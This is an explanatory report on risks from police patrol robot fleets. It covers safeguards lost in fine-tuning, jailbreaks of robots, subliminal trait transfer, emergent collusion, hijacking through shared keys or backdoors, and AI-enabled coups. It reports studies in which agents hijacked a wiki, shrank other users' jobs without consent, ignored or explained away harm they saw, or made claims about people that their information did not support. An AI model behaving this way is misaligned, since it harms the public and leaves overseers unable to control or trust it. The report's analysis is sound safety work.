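The comparison with text-only tests is more reliable. The fully trained model scored 41 on 150 questions without images, compared with 71 on the tests with images. A police force that tested a robot only by typing questions would therefore underestimate the problem. Gulati and Raval also tried to repair the model by training it on harmless examples and by adjusting its internal signals. Both methods reduced the harmful behaviour considerably, but neither removed all of it.

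### How far this applies to patrol robots

The T2's vision model labels what is in an image and never receives requests it should refuse, so it doesn't have the kind of safeguards that Qi and colleagues tested. Retraining could still make it worse at recognising some objects. For example, a detector retrained on winter images of dark hoods might become worse at recognising pale summer helmets.

The language model is more exposed. If it lost its safeguards, a T2 might insult a tourist or give dangerous advice, but this would not by itself change who gets a helmet warning. If SUPCON fine-tuned the model to add traffic knowledge in the September upgrade, Qi and colleagues' results are a good reason to repeat the safety tests. If the model instead looks up traffic rules in a document, its weights have not changed and this risk doesn't arise.

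The risk would be greater for a robot that used one model to interpret a scene, talk to people and decide how to act, because damage from training on one task might affect the others. However, even Gulati and Raval tested only answers in words, and a model that gives a prejudiced description of a photograph would not necessarily make a robot block the wrong person's path. None of these experiments measured the physical behaviour of a patrol robot.

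The type of data also matters. Betley and colleagues, and Gulati and Raval, deliberately trained their models on harmful examples, which a police force is unlikely to do. Ordinary street recordings are closer to the harmless collections that Qi and colleagues used, but those experiments involved models from 2023, and the effect may be larger or smaller in newer ones. Prejudiced labels from officers would fall between the two. Labels from another AI model carry a further risk. *Language models transmit behavioural traits through hidden signals in data* found that models can pick up traits from each other's outputs.

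There is still no clear evidence that police robots train on duty. In December 2025 a Hangzhou traffic police officer claimed that the city's first robot was learning continuously at real intersections, according to a China Daily report in The Nation, a Thai newspaper, but the report does not explain how the training worked. If each city trained its own copy, the robots in just one city might lose a safeguard, and nobody elsewhere would have a reason to look for the problem.

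### When is a difference a fault?

Cities have good reasons to want identical robots to behave differently. Singapore's robots looked for smokers, while police in Tunisia used robots to enforce a pandemic curfew, according to Isaacs and colleagues. A fleet that served both places would need different rules in each. Changing the language of the warnings or the list of offences is proper adaptation if the city chose the change deliberately and can give a public reason for it.

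The extra false accusations in City B fail this test, because no city would choose to accuse more innocent riders over their pale helmets. The fault comes from using the same unchanged robot in both cities, so correcting it means making the robots differ.

Suppose City B raises the certainty its robots need before giving a warning. The false-alarm rate falls from 8.6% to 2%, which cuts false warnings from 163 to 38, but correct warnings also fall, from 95 to 80 of the 100 riders without helmets. City B might reasonably accept this trade, while City A, where false alarms were already rare, might keep the old setting. Retraining on local images might avoid the loss of correct warnings, but it would bring back the risk of forgetting.

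Unequal patrols are harder to judge, since a district with more collisions may need more robots. But Isaacs and colleagues warn that disparities in where police deploy robots could add to existing inequality. The robots' own records aren't enough to show that a district needs more patrols, because they depend on where the city already sends robots.

To find out why robots police two cities differently, engineers can first give a robot from each city the same settings and recordings. If the outputs differ, the robots probably have different weights or software, because of local training or a missed update. If the outputs match, the engineers can compare false-alarm rates on each city's own streets, which would reveal a problem like the pale helmets. If those rates also match and only the patrols differ, they can use random patrols to check whether the difference reflects the offences committed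 in each city.

An adaptation that was right when a city approved it can also become a fault later. City B chose its setting for one version of the vision model. If the next release recognises pale helmets correctly, the higher setting will prevent few false warnings but may still cause the robots to miss offenders. If the release assigns higher certainties to everything, the false warnings could return even though City B has changed nothing.

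## Could a fleet act together in ways nobody planned?

Several robots doing the same thing at once can look like a group with a plan. They may be receiving the same commands from a control platform, or running the same policy in the same situation. They may also be reacting to one another, which can produce collective behaviour, a pattern that no single robot shows alone. Or they may have a joint aim, so that each robot adjusts its actions to help the group reach a result. Only this last case is close to what people fear when they ask whether robots could conspire.

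### Four causes that look alike

Robotaxis have shown all these causes on real streets except a joint aim. In May 2026, empty Waymo cars drove one after another into Battleview Drive, a dead-end street in Atlanta, turned round and left. One resident said 50 cars came in an hour, according to TribLive. FOX 5 Atlanta's *Why a fleet of self-driving Waymo SUVs flooded a quiet Atlanta street* reports that Waymo positions cars near busy areas to meet demand, and that the company blamed "routing behavior". A single platform therefore probably sent the cars there, though Waymo did not explain the error.

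*Double Parked Box Truck Confuses 20+ Waymos* (Herger, 2026) describes a video of 23 Waymos queued behind a van in San Francisco. The van had apparently parked in a traffic lane, and a double solid line kept the Waymos from passing it. If every car had the same rule against crossing the line, they could have formed the queue without communicating. Cars further back may just have been waiting for the one in front, as human drivers would.

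In a San Francisco car park in 2024, Waymos honked at one another at night because each reacted to the others' movements.

No robots on the street appear to have developed a joint aim by themselves. The nearest case involves software agents whose shared goal came from people. *Worse Together* (Paliskara, Namchittai and Lampinen, 2026) mentions a swarm of OpenAI agents that hijacked a public wiki, and notes that such misbehaviour arose even though the agents shared the goal of solving a security task.

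| Cause | Street example | Record or test that would identify it |
|---|---|---|
| One platform | Empty cars in an Atlanta dead end | The dispatch log contains an order to each robot before it moved |
| Shared policy | Queue behind a van in San Francisco | One robot, alone in the same situation, does the same |
| Reaction | Honking in a car park | The behaviour stops when engineers remove the other robots |
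| Joint aim | None known | When the usual action is blocked, the robots find other actions with the same result |

To illustrate the last test, suppose two patrol robots always stand at opposite ends of an alley, and residents suspect them of keeping people out. Roadworks then close one end. A robot that only follows a patrol rule would not be expected to look for another entrance. If the robot at the closed end moved to a gap in the fence, and the pair kept covering the remaining entrances as the layout changed, a joint aim of keeping people out would become a plausible explanation. Engineers would still have to check that no platform order had moved the robots.

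### When robots react to one another

Waymo had added a feature that made a car honk if another came too close while reversing towards it. According to Engadget's *Waymo driverless cars have gotten inexplicably chatty*, the company said this worked well in the city, but it had not expected so much honking in its own car parks. heise's *Honking in parking lots at night* describes chain reactions of honking as the cars parked. A neighbour told the Los Angeles Times that the noise had gone on at all hours for two weeks (*Driverless Waymo taxis disturb peace, sleep in Bay Area by honking*, 2024). Waymo fixed the problem with a software update.

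Each car did what its engineers had intended, so a test of one car in ordinary traffic would have found nothing wrong. Crowding makes chain reactions much worse. Suppose each reaction sets off *R* further reactions on average. If *R* is below 1, one initial reaction leads to a total of

$$1 + R + R^2 + \dots = \frac{1}{1-R}$$

With a few robots in a large yard, *R* might be 0.2, which gives 1.25 reactions in total. In a packed car park it might be 0.9, which gives 10. If *R* is 1 or above, the chain can continue until something else stops it.

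The T2 could have a similar problem. If two T2s stood within earshot, one might answer the other's warning as if a tourist had spoken, and the other might reply. There is no report of this happening.

Engineers can also use reactions between neighbours to produce a pattern they want. The Wyss Institute's *A self-organizing thousand-robot swarm* describes 1,024 Kilobots, robots a few centimetres across, that arranged themselves into a star or the letter K. Four robots marked the origin of a coordinate system. The rest received an image of the shape, followed the edge of the group, and tracked their distance from the origin and their relative position. Nobody steered them after the first command, and the researchers proved mathematically that the rules would lead to the right shape. A fleet can therefore act as a group without a central controller, but in this case people had chosen both the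 result and the rules.

It is harder to predict the result when each robot learns its own rules. In the simulation by Bektas and colleagues, the learning units split into two opposing streams only when they filled more than about 30% of the positions on the ring. At lower densities they all moved the same way, so a trial with few units would not have revealed the split. The streams were more evenly balanced than they would have been if each unit had chosen independently, so the units were adjusting to one another. Their average reward rose at first, then fell at about the time the streams formed.

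Copies can make the same moves without observing one another directly if they all read the same report. In *Groups of AI agents underuse resources despite shared evidence of increased capacity*, Ezaki, Imura and Nishinari (2026) gave 16 language-model agents one job each and a choice of two servers. In each round, server A could process six jobs and server B two. The agents could not exchange messages, but in one test they all saw the previous round's totals. All 16 chose A, the ten whose jobs A rejected all switched to B, and the eight still waiting all returned to A. The same thing happened in all 12 groups. The jobs finished sooner when the researchers hid the totals, even though the switching looked organised. Patrol robots that read the same list of free charging points could crowd together in the same way.

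In another test, groups of nine agents running Anthropic's Claude Haiku 5.5 saw a record showing that server A had recovered from a failure. All nine sent their jobs to A, which completed six, and server B received none. Together, the servers could have completed eight. If each agent had chosen A with 75% probability and B otherwise, the group would have completed 7.4 jobs on average. With two other models, giving each agent a different number, without saying how to use it, spread the requests out and increased the number of completed jobs.

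### Coordination that agents learn

Agents that keep learning can settle into joint behaviour that benefits them but harms other people. The best-studied example is pricing. In 2020, Calvano and colleagues simulated competing firms that set prices by Q-learning, which keeps a running estimate of the reward from each action in each situation. It usually picks the action with the highest estimate and sometimes tries others. According to *Mitigating Emergent Collusion in LLM Pricing Agents* (2026), the simulated firms kept prices above the competitive level without explicit communication. Calvano and colleagues thought the software had learned to make undercutting unprofitable by retaliating when a rival cut its price.

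*Algorithmic Collusion Without Deterrence* (2026) repeated the simulation and confirmed the high prices, but rejected that explanation. A one-round price cut did lose money in 92% of pairs. But the researchers calculated that the best possible change of strategy, which the agents had never tried, would raise profit by 17.5% on average against a partner that had stopped learning. When they paired agents from separate training runs, coordination fell by 80%, so it depended heavily on the agents learning together. *Misspecified Estimate-then-Optimize Leads to Supra-Competitive Prices* (2026) found that much simpler pricing methods can also raise prices, without any learned threats.

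Mixing different models in a fleet may not prevent unplanned coordination. *Who Leads and Who Collects* (2026) cites earlier work in which language-model agents told briefly to maximise profit reached high prices within a few dozen rounds. Its own experiments found that using different models in one market did not in itself reduce collusion. This matters because studies had typically assumed identical or nearly identical agents in very simplified markets, as *On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion* (2026) points out.

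A badly chosen reward could give patrol robots an opportunity to collude, as the pricing agents did. Suppose a police force ranks two learning robots by how many offences each reports, and every report uses battery power. If both report few offences, they tie and save power, just as two firms both profit if neither cuts its price. The robots would not have to communicate, but they would have to keep learning on duty, and no police robot is known to do that. Swapping partners, which revealed the pricing agents' collusion, would reveal little in a fleet of exact copies, because every new partner has the same weights as the old one.

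Language-model agents can also form conventions, which are arbitrary habits that work because everyone shares them, like driving on the right. Ashery and colleagues (2025) repeatedly paired agents, asked each agent to choose a name from a list, and rewarded matching choices. Whole populations settled on one name and could develop a strong bias that the agents did not have individually. A police force that tested its robots one at a time would miss such a bias.

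MIT Technology Review's *Robots Evolve to Deceive* describes a 2007 experiment in which Laurent Keller's team in Lausanne built small wheeled robots with a programmed "genome" that determined how they responded to their surroundings. Only robots that found "food" passed on their genomes. After 500 generations, which took about a week, robots that shared genes used blue lights to signal food to one another. When the team added robots with different genomes, members of the original group sometimes flashed their lights far from the food, which drew the newcomers away.

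The robots could deceive without intending to, because selection could favour any signal that helped their genome spread. Patrol robots with identical software are as closely related as robots can be, but they do not reproduce by outcompeting unrelated robots. Their makers do select software, though, by keeping the versions that score well. If fewer complaints meant a better score, makers might keep a version that steered its robots away from people likely to complain.

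### Traits that pass between copies

A fleet could also acquire a shared trait by accident if some robots trained on the output of others. In subliminal learning, a trait passes from a "teacher" model to a "student" through data unrelated to the trait. In 2025, Cloud and colleagues biased a teacher towards an animal and had it generate sequences of numbers. They removed everything except the numbers and trained a student on them. The student then favoured the same animal. Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026) explain in *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining* that the effect did not appear between models with independently chosen starting weights.

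A model with two weights, *u* and *v*, both starting at 0, shows why the starting point matters. The model's output on number tasks is *u* + *v*, and its preference for owls is *u*. Training the teacher to prefer owls raises *u* to 1, which also raises its number output to 1. The student starts with both weights at 0, as the teacher did, and trains only to match the teacher's new number output. Both weights affect that output equally, so training raises each to 0.5. The student now has half the teacher's preference for owls, although its training data contained nothing about owls. In a model organised differently, the preference might depend on a third weight that has no effect on the numbers, and the same training would leave it unchanged.

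Tang and colleagues found that a shared start makes a large difference but is not necessary. They used small language models and counted a run as a success if the student was more likely than every comparison model to name the target animal.

| Relation between teacher and student | Successful runs | Median rise in those runs (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|
| Same model | 97% | 35.3 |
| Same starting weights, different order of training data | 47% | 6.0 |
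| Different starting weights and order | 19% | 0.8 |

Copies had no consistent advantage when students learned from the teacher's full list of probabilities instead of from its numbers.

Researchers disagree about how often this would happen in practice. Nief, Fu and colleagues found in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (2026) that the effect disappeared when they trained all of a model's weights instead of a small added set. The effect also depended on the wording of the model's standing instructions. In one test, a student model named wolves in 8.9% of answers before training. After training, it named them in 50.4% of answers when given the same instructions as in training, but in only 12.9% when given none. However, Tang and colleagues found transfer when they trained all the weights of a small model, so the training method does not seem to fully explain the effect.

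Transfer through ordinary output was strongest between copies, and the robots in a patrol fleet are copies. A frozen fleet is safe from this transfer because none of its robots trains on another's output. The risk would arise if a maker retrained the robots in one city and then trained the rest on their records. If the retrained robots had become biased, deleting the visibly biased records might not stop the bias from spreading to the others.

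### Teams that do worse than one agent

Experiments suggest that AI agents that behave well alone can neglect safety in a team, which is a more ordinary danger than learned collusion. *Aligning AI Teams* (Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues, 2026) compared a single agent with a team of one manager and eight programmers, all running the same Anthropic model. One task was to write software that decides which hospital patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The software was supposed to catch at least 95% of cases at an average cost of no more than $1,000 per patient. Treatment cost $4,000 and discharge $500, so the agents had to choose between the two goals.

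The researchers tested five models, usually running each set-up about 30 times. With the most capable model, Mythos Preview, the share of sepsis cases caught by the team's software was 59 percentage points lower than the share caught by the single agent's. The gap was about 35 points for two other models and 5 points or less for the remaining two. On a second task, a news recommender that was supposed to avoid misinformation, Mythos Preview had the smallest gap, at 3 points, so a good result on one task did not reliably predict a good result on another.

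Much of the sepsis gap came from diffusion of responsibility, in which each member of a group leaves a problem to the others. Agents in teams tested the finished system less often, and when they saw harm, they were more likely to ignore it, explain it away or pass the problem on. Differences in testing, noticing harm and trying to fix it accounted for 84% of the gap on the sepsis task, but the link was weaker on the news task.

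Group chats and mutual reviews did not reliably help. The most reliable remedy was to have the manager write a safety document for everyone and to make one programmer safety lead, with authority to change any part of the system. Even then, one model scored 8 points below the single agent on the news task. All the models came from Anthropic, so other companies' models may respond differently.

Paliskara and colleagues studied agents that each served a different person but shared a resource. They tested up to five models in 77 scenarios and compared one agent acting for everybody with separate agents that could exchange messages. The table shows Claude Opus 5's results as percentages of the best achievable outcome.

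| Shared resource | One agent for all | Separate agents | Separate agents with a successful remedy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Computing budget | 64% | 30% | Better than one agent in groups of four and eight, with a lead told to rank jobs by value |
| Queue for software changes | 92% | 81% | 97%, with a lead and a stated order of priority |
| Clinic calendar | 84.3% | 70.5% | 95.3%, with strict booking instructions |

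Larger teams often did less. In the budget task, the share of Claude Sonnet 5 agents that took any action fell from 66% in teams of four to 10% in teams of sixteen. Without messages, separate agents in the same task achieved only 7% of the best outcome for Opus 5 and 2% for Sonnet 5.

In the fourth setting, agents placed group orders or bookings for their users. One agent acting for everybody honoured a particular user's request about twice as often as separate agents did. A team member nearly always sent the request to the agent that completed the order, but that agent received it in time in only 47–67% of cases. Appointing a lead made almost no difference here. Blocking the order until the agent had read its messages fixed 73% of failed Opus 5 runs, while rerunning them unchanged fixed 46%.

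These agents wrote software and made bookings, so the numbers do not carry over to robots on a street, but patrol robots could neglect tasks in the same way. If three of them see a man collapse, each might leave the emergency call to the others. A rule that the nearest robot always calls would be safer than a group chat. In more than half of the booking runs with Claude models, an agent also made a claim about a person that its information did not support. This would be a serious problem in policing, because one robot could pass on an unfounded claim that someone is dangerous, and the whole fleet might then act on it.

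### Could a fleet conspire?

Campedelli (2025), in *A Criminology of Machines*, argues that criminologists should prepare for harm that arises when AI agents interact. The paper distinguishes deviant behaviour, which departs from what people expect, from unlawful and criminal behaviour. Two agents that distort prices together might be deviant without breaking any law. Conspiracy requires more than such a pattern, because the robots would have to agree on an aim that nobody gave them and act on it together. To do that, they would need a way to communicate and a memory.

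| Requirement | The T2, as publicly described | What a more general model could add |
|---|---|---|
| Channel | A data link to the police platform, a loudspeaker, a microphone, a screen and arms; no reported direct messages between robots | Messages in ordinary language, or notes in shared files |
| Memory | Records of offences; no public evidence that its weights change on duty | Written plans kept from one task to the next |
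| Aim | Software that detects four offences, answers questions and chooses where to stand; no known part that sets long-term goals | Long tasks, with steps that the model chooses itself |

The T2 thus has possible channels and some memory, but its published description includes nothing that would give it a hidden aim. A robot built around a general model could have more channels, more memory and a hidden aim. Even then, identical weights would not give the robots a common aim. In the budget experiment, agents running the same GPT or Qwen model stopped or shrank one another's jobs without consent about four to seven times per run, because each worked for a different user.

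The server experiment supports the idea that copies can coordinate without a communication channel, by each working out what the others would do, but only for plans in which they all do the same thing. Many plans need different roles, such as one robot blocking a camera's view while another deletes a record. If eight copies each picked one of eight roles at random, they would fill all eight only about once in 416 attempts. Different serial numbers could help the robots divide up the roles, as different numbers did in the experiment, and so could the different things that robots see on different streets.

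The poor teamwork in these experiments also makes a successful conspiracy less likely for now. This may not last, because a clear leader and a shared written plan helped teams pursue safety and would presumably help them pursue a harmful aim too.

A police force that suspected its robots of acting together should first rule out orders from a person with access to the platform. It could then read the robots' messages and stored notes, and cut the links between them in a trial. If the behaviour continued, the force would still have to test one robot alone to find out why. The robots might be behaving alike because they run the same policy, or they might still be reacting or signalling to others they can see or hear.

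## Who could take control of a whole fleet?

A patrol fleet that acts as a group may be following one person's orders. That person could be an intruder, someone at the manufacturer or in the manufacturer's government, or an official who lawfully commands the police. There appears to be no public report of any of these people misusing a whole patrol fleet, so the evidence comes from security tests on other robots, a dispute over power equipment, and the history of how human police and soldiers have responded to unlawful orders.

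### How one weakness exposes every robot

A robot that takes commands over a network needs a way to tell its operator from a stranger, usually a secret digital key. Someone who extracts the key from one robot can control only that robot if every robot has a different key, but can control the whole fleet if the maker gave them all the same one.

Suppose an intruder has a 0.5% chance each year of extracting the key from any given robot. With *n* robots and one shared key, the chance of losing the whole fleet within a year is

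$$1 - 0.995^{\,n}$$

| Robots in the fleet | Separate keys: average robots lost per year | Shared key: chance of losing all | Shared key: average robots lost per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 0.25 | 22% | 11 |
| 200 | 1 | 63% | 127 |

Unlike the correlated breakdowns described earlier, a shared key also raises the average loss, because each extra robot is another place someone could steal the key from. Expanding the fleet from 50 robots to 200 nearly triples the chance that someone takes control of all of it.

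Many robots also stay connected to a cloud server that checks who is making a request and passes on commands or video. A mistake in that check can expose every connected robot to a remote intruder. Gong and colleagues add that an intruder in the cloud service could feed false information to a robot's model. A patrol robot could then match faces against a forged wanted list while working as its engineers intended.

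Robots with the same flaw may be able to infect one another over short-range radio links such as Bluetooth. Hangzhou's T2s would be hard to infect this way while they stood at separate junctions, but much easier if they charged side by side overnight. An infection that spread only this way would be unlikely to reach another province.

The update system is probably the most valuable target, because it is designed to change the software on every unit. Makers normally protect updates with a digital signature, which each robot checks before installing anything. Someone who steals the signing key can sign any software they like, and it will pass that check.

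### Three findings about robots on the market

In July 2026, a US national security determination on foreign robots cited three published security reports, which The Hacker News summarises. In the most recent, from early 2026, a researcher found a way to access thousands of household robots, including their live camera feeds, microphone audio and floor plans of people's homes. A single vulnerability reportedly exposed up to 7,000 robots (National Law Review, 2026).

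Another report, from September 2025, describes four flaws that researchers found related to the Bluetooth connection of two robot dogs and two humanoids from Unitree, the maker of the H2-X humanoid. Together, the flaws gave the researchers full control of the robot's computer, and an infected robot could spread the attack to others nearby. The report warns of a "humanoid botnet", a network of hijacked robots under one controller.

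The oldest report, from spring 2025, describes the Go1, an earlier Unitree robot dog with a remote-access service called CloudSail. Anyone with the right key to that service could take full control of the robots. The Decoder's *FCC bans new Chinese robots and power inverters* (2026) says the determination presents this as an apparent backdoor, a hidden way in that was already present when the robots were sold. From outside, a deliberate backdoor can look just like a maintenance service that someone forgot to remove, so the finding doesn't establish what Unitree intended.

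All three findings come from researchers. According to The Hacker News, the US documents identify no confirmed attack campaign against robots in use. None of the findings concerns SUPCON, and no public assessment of the T2's security exists. But the findings show that makers have more than once sold robots with a weakness that affected every unit of a model.

An intruder may not need a key. Gong and colleagues cite experiments in which researchers used jailbreaks (instructions worded to get around a model's safeguards) to make robots controlled by language models, including a Unitree Go2, carry out harmful actions. The same wording would probably work on every copy of the same model. The T2's language model answers questions, and nothing published suggests that it steers the robot, so a jailbreak would be more likely to produce an offensive answer than a dangerous movement.

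Control of the T2's central platform would be more serious. An intruder might make the robots give signals that contradict the traffic lights at several junctions at once. Officers would probably notice within minutes and switch the robots off. An intruder who only watched through the cameras could go unnoticed for months, which makes surveillance the more likely aim for a patient attacker.

### The manufacturer's switch

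A manufacturer that repairs its robots remotely already has access to them, so it doesn't have to find a weakness. Depending on how the system works, the same access could let it watch through the cameras, change the robots' behaviour or turn them off. A government with authority over the company could order it to do any of these things.

The closest real case involves power inverters, which convert direct current from solar panels and batteries into alternating current for the grid. According to The Hacker News, a foreign manufacturer remotely disabled inverters after a dispute with a US distributor. The US documents do not name the manufacturer. A supplier in a contract dispute with a police force could disable its robots in the same way, without any government being involved.

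On 28 July 2026, the Federal Communications Commission (FCC), the US telecommunications regulator, added foreign-produced "advanced robotic devices" to its Covered List. New equipment on this list cannot get the authorisation that most electronic devices need before being imported or sold in the United States. In its public notice, the FCC (2026) quotes a warning from the determination behind the listing that hostile actors could use robots' data to spy on Americans or "to remotely commandeer the robots".

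According to the law firm Cooley (2026), the definition covers machines that move on the ground, operate at a distance from a person, and weigh more than 4.4 pounds (2 kilograms) including any docking station. They must also have a sensor, a network connection of at least modest speed, and software that controls functions such as movement or data collection. The definition is broad enough to include robot vacuum cleaners, and it would also include a T2. It excludes connected road vehicles, drones, medical devices and fixed industrial robots.

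"Foreign-produced" has an unusual meaning here, because the company's nationality makes no difference. According to Sidley's *FCC Adds All Foreign-Produced Advanced Robotic Devices to the Covered List* (2026), a robot avoids the listing only if its maker manufactures it in the United States and American components account for more than 65% of its total component cost, rising to 75% in 2029.

The listing has no special rule for police robots, so a police force's position depends on what it buys and when:

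| Robot | Effect of the listing |
|---|---|
| Foreign-made robot that a city's police already own | They may keep using it |
| More units of a foreign-made model authorised before 28 July 2026 | Import and sale remain legal |
| New foreign-made model | No import or sale unless the Department of War approves it |
| New model that meets the American manufacturing and cost tests | None |
| Any robot that a federal agency buys | None |
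| Driverless patrol car | None, because connected vehicles fall under a separate rule |

A fact sheet from the FCC (2026) limits the exemption for government buyers to the federal government, so city police forces don't qualify. The listing can't affect US Immigration and Customs Enforcement's plan to buy robot dogs, wherever Boston Dynamics makes them, because it is a federal agency. Congress may narrow the exemption. In July, the House of Representatives passed a defence bill that would stop the Department of Defense from buying humanoids produced by foreign adversaries, according to Cleary Gottlieb's *FCC Adds Foreign-Produced Robotics, Power Inverters to Covered List* (2026).

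FCC rules also restrict changes to equipment on the list, including robots that police already own. Without special permission, a robot authorised before the listing couldn't have received even a security patch, according to Sidley. The FCC granted that permission the same day for software updates that reduce harm to users, and it lasts until at least 1 January 2029. Hardware changes need a separate waiver, and the FCC granted the first one for a robot in autumn 2026, according to The Legal 500's *Covered List Roundup* (2026).

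If the permission for software updates ends in 2029, a police force could be left with robots that have known weaknesses it can't repair. Consumer Reports' *What the FCC Ban on Foreign-Made Robot Vacuums Means for U.S. Consumers* raises this risk for household robots, but adds that the government may extend the deadline, as it has for routers. Most forces, though, will first be affected by the FCC listing when they want to replace their robots. Morrison Foerster's *Foreign-Produced Technology in the Crosshairs* (2026) similarly predicts that the risk for companies will come from replacing and upgrading devices, rather than from current stock. Carey's *FCC's Drone Listing Hits Public Safety Agencies* reported that an earlier listing of foreign drones had already left police and emergency services uncertain.

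### Does place of manufacture measure security?

Critics say the listing is based on where a robot comes from instead of whether it is secure. Manufacturers can ask the Department of War for an exemption, called conditional approval. They must describe their ownership and supply chain and present a plan for moving production to the United States. Justin Stewart, who works on digital privacy and security at Consumer Reports, said the process contains "not one question about encryption, or authentication".

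Two invented robots show how far origin and control can diverge. Each has components that cost $10,000.

Robot A has $7,000 of American parts, but its main computer and radio module are foreign. Engineers abroad wrote its software and hold its update key. The listing doesn't cover it if its maker assembles it in Texas. Robot B has an American computer, radio and software, but its motors and battery come from Japan and cost $4,000. People outside the United States can't control Robot B, yet the listing covers it even if its maker assembles it in the same town as Robot A.

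Other rules close part of this gap. Since October 2026, the FCC has refused authorisation to many products that contain certain chips and similar components from companies named on the list, such as Huawei. According to Sidley, applicants for an exemption must also state where they designed the robot and its onboard software. But Robot A needs no exemption, so its maker would not have to disclose this.

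Defenders of the listing can reasonably reply to the complaint about encryption that it keeps strangers out but doesn't protect against a manufacturer that holds the keys, and that testers can't easily rule out a hidden function. According to the determination, as reported by The Decoder, some countries forbid companies to tell customers about security flaws. A buyer worried about a hostile government therefore has good reason to ask which governments can give the manufacturer orders.

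However, this reply supports a test of who controls the software, servers and update keys, which the price of a robot's motors does little to show. The US rule for connected cars is closer to such a test because it is based on links to China or Russia. Under the robot listing, a Chinese-owned factory in the United States could meet the cost test, while a Swedish lawnmower company needed an exemption.

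The exemptions suggest that the government cares at least as much about bringing factories to the United States as about security. Steptoe's *FCC Conditional Approvals For Advanced Robots Show A Path Forward For Manufacturers* (2026) reports that the first two robot approvals have no end date. They last as long as the company keeps to its plan for American production and the products pass "updated vetting". The government therefore assesses the products in some way, but it has published little about how.

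By late October, seven robot makers had approval, according to Steptoe's *FCC Announces Further Covered List Conditional Approvals* (2026). Most make machines that mow lawns, clean floors or carry goods. Across all product types, 71 companies had approval by November and had promised to invest $4.4 billion, according to Steptoe's *FCC Moves Full Speed Ahead On Covered List* (2026).

### Domestic suppliers have a switch too

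A domestic supplier has the same technical power as a foreign one. If an American company supplied 30 police forces and kept remote access for updates, one employee with the right credentials might be able to affect all 30 fleets. The FCC listing would not prevent this. SUPCON is the domestic supplier for Chinese cities, and there is no public account of whether it can reach the T2s in all eight cities through its own link.

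*AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), by Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar of the research institute Forethought, describes a more extreme danger, in which the head of an AI company builds systems with a secret loyalty. These could include military robots that pass every security test and later obey whoever secretly controls them. Nobody has found such a robot. The paper recommends that governments buy AI for critical systems from several independent suppliers, so that no single supplier controls everything. A city with two makes of patrol robot would lose only some of them if one supplier turned its robots off.

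A domestic supplier has some advantages for the buyer. Courts can order it to restore a service, and police can arrest its employees. These remedies work well in a billing dispute but are much weaker if the buyer's own government is behind the misuse, because the supplier has to obey that government.

A city could instead run the servers and keep the update keys itself. This would take control away from the supplier, but the people who command the city's police would then control the whole fleet.

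### Human officers as a check on their commanders

The main argument of *AI-Enabled Coups* is that advanced AI could let a very small group seize power, because the group would no longer need other people's help. Davidson also discusses the paper in AXRP's *Tom Davidson on AI-enabled Coups* (2025), an interview that begins with how coups work without AI. The paper is about systems far more capable than a T2. Applied to policing, its reasoning can be put in five steps:

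1. Using force against a large number of people takes many officers, as well as the drivers, dispatchers and guards who support them.
2. Each of these people can refuse, stall or warn someone, and some of them do.
3. Leaders know this, so they hesitate to give orders that might fail in public.
4. Robots under one command carry out an order without anyone else having to agree to it.
5. Each post that passes from a human to a robot therefore removes a possible refusal, and a leader with enough robots needs almost nobody's consent.

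History only partly supports the second step. In August 1991, hardline Soviet officials tried to take power in Moscow. Members of Alpha, the KGB's special forces unit, refused to storm the Russian parliament building, and the coup collapsed within days.

South Korea's president, Yoon Suk Yeol, declared martial law on the night of 3 December 2024 and sent troops to the National Assembly. Police blocked the gates, and some lawmakers had to climb over the fence. Soldiers got into the building but did not drag the members out, and all 190 lawmakers present voted to end martial law. When the Constitutional Court removed Yoon from office in April 2025, it said the vote had happened quickly because citizens resisted and because soldiers and police carried out their orders passively.

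Other forces obeyed much worse orders. In July 1942, the commander of a German police battalion ordered about 500 men in the Polish village of Józefów to shoot the Jewish women, children and old people there. He offered to excuse the older men who did not feel able to do it. According to Christopher Browning's history *Ordinary Men* (1992), only about a dozen men accepted at first, and the battalion killed at least 1,500 people that day. More men dropped out once the shooting began, but too few to stop it.

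A refusal can also fail because someone else carries out the order. In May 1989, General Xu Qinxian refused to lead the 38th Group Army into Beijing against the protesters around Tiananmen Square. His superiors replaced him, and the troops went in under other officers.

Refusal is therefore an unreliable check that depends on how many people refuse and at what point. Robots could remove it long before they had replaced everyone. Suppose an operation to seal off a city centre has 100 posts and fails if fewer than 70 of them are working. Let *h* be the share of posts that humans hold and *x* the share of those humans who refuse, and assume that the robots always obey. The refusals stop the operation only if

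$$h\,x > 0.30$$

| Posts that humans hold | Share of humans who must refuse |
|---|---|
| 100 | More than 30% |
| 60 | More than 50% |
| 40 | More than 75% |
| 30 or fewer | Even a unanimous refusal fails |

An operation with 60 human officers and 40 robots still looks mostly human, but it can continue even if a third of the officers refuse to take part. People are also more willing to refuse when they expect others to join them, so needing more refusals to stop the operation might discourage even officers who object to it.

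### Does the argument apply to patrol robots?

The fourth step is the weakest for now, because today's patrol robots can't fill the posts in this example. A T2 can stand in a street and speak, but it can't hold back a crowd or arrest anyone. Robots also depend on people to charge, repair and dispatch them. By shutting down the control platform, one administrator could stop more robots than any single officer in Moscow or Seoul could have stopped soldiers. But a leader would need only a few loyal administrators, who would be much easier to choose than thousands of loyal soldiers.

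Patrol robots could make commanders less dependent on their officers' cooperation, even if the robots never used force. If the robots' cameras located the organisers of a protest, commanders could send a small group of loyal officers to arrest them and wouldn't need the rest of the force. *Embodied AI* (Perlo, Robey and colleagues, 2025) warns that people within governments or companies could use robots' data to follow individuals around the clock and suppress dissent. It also mentions a coup involving robots as an eventual possibility. The paper deals mainly with civilian robots and says that police uses deserve separate study.

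Officers' reluctance to follow orders can also do harm. Officers sometimes delay when lawfully ordered to protect an unpopular minority, while a robot would carry out that order as readily as any other. How much a society loses by replacing officers with robots therefore depends on how often its commanders give unlawful orders and how often its officers resist them. In a country with independent courts and few such orders, the loss may be small in most years but very large in a year when officers would have resisted one.

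### Building AI that refuses unlawful orders

One response is to design machines that can refuse orders too. In *Law-Following AI*, O'Keefe, Ramakrishnan and colleagues (2025) propose that AI agents in high-stakes settings such as government should be loyal to the people they serve only within the law. For example, an agent would refuse an order to violate core parts of constitutional or criminal law. O'Keefe and colleagues call agents without this limit "AI henchmen" and argue that a government staffed largely by them would be much more prone to tyranny.

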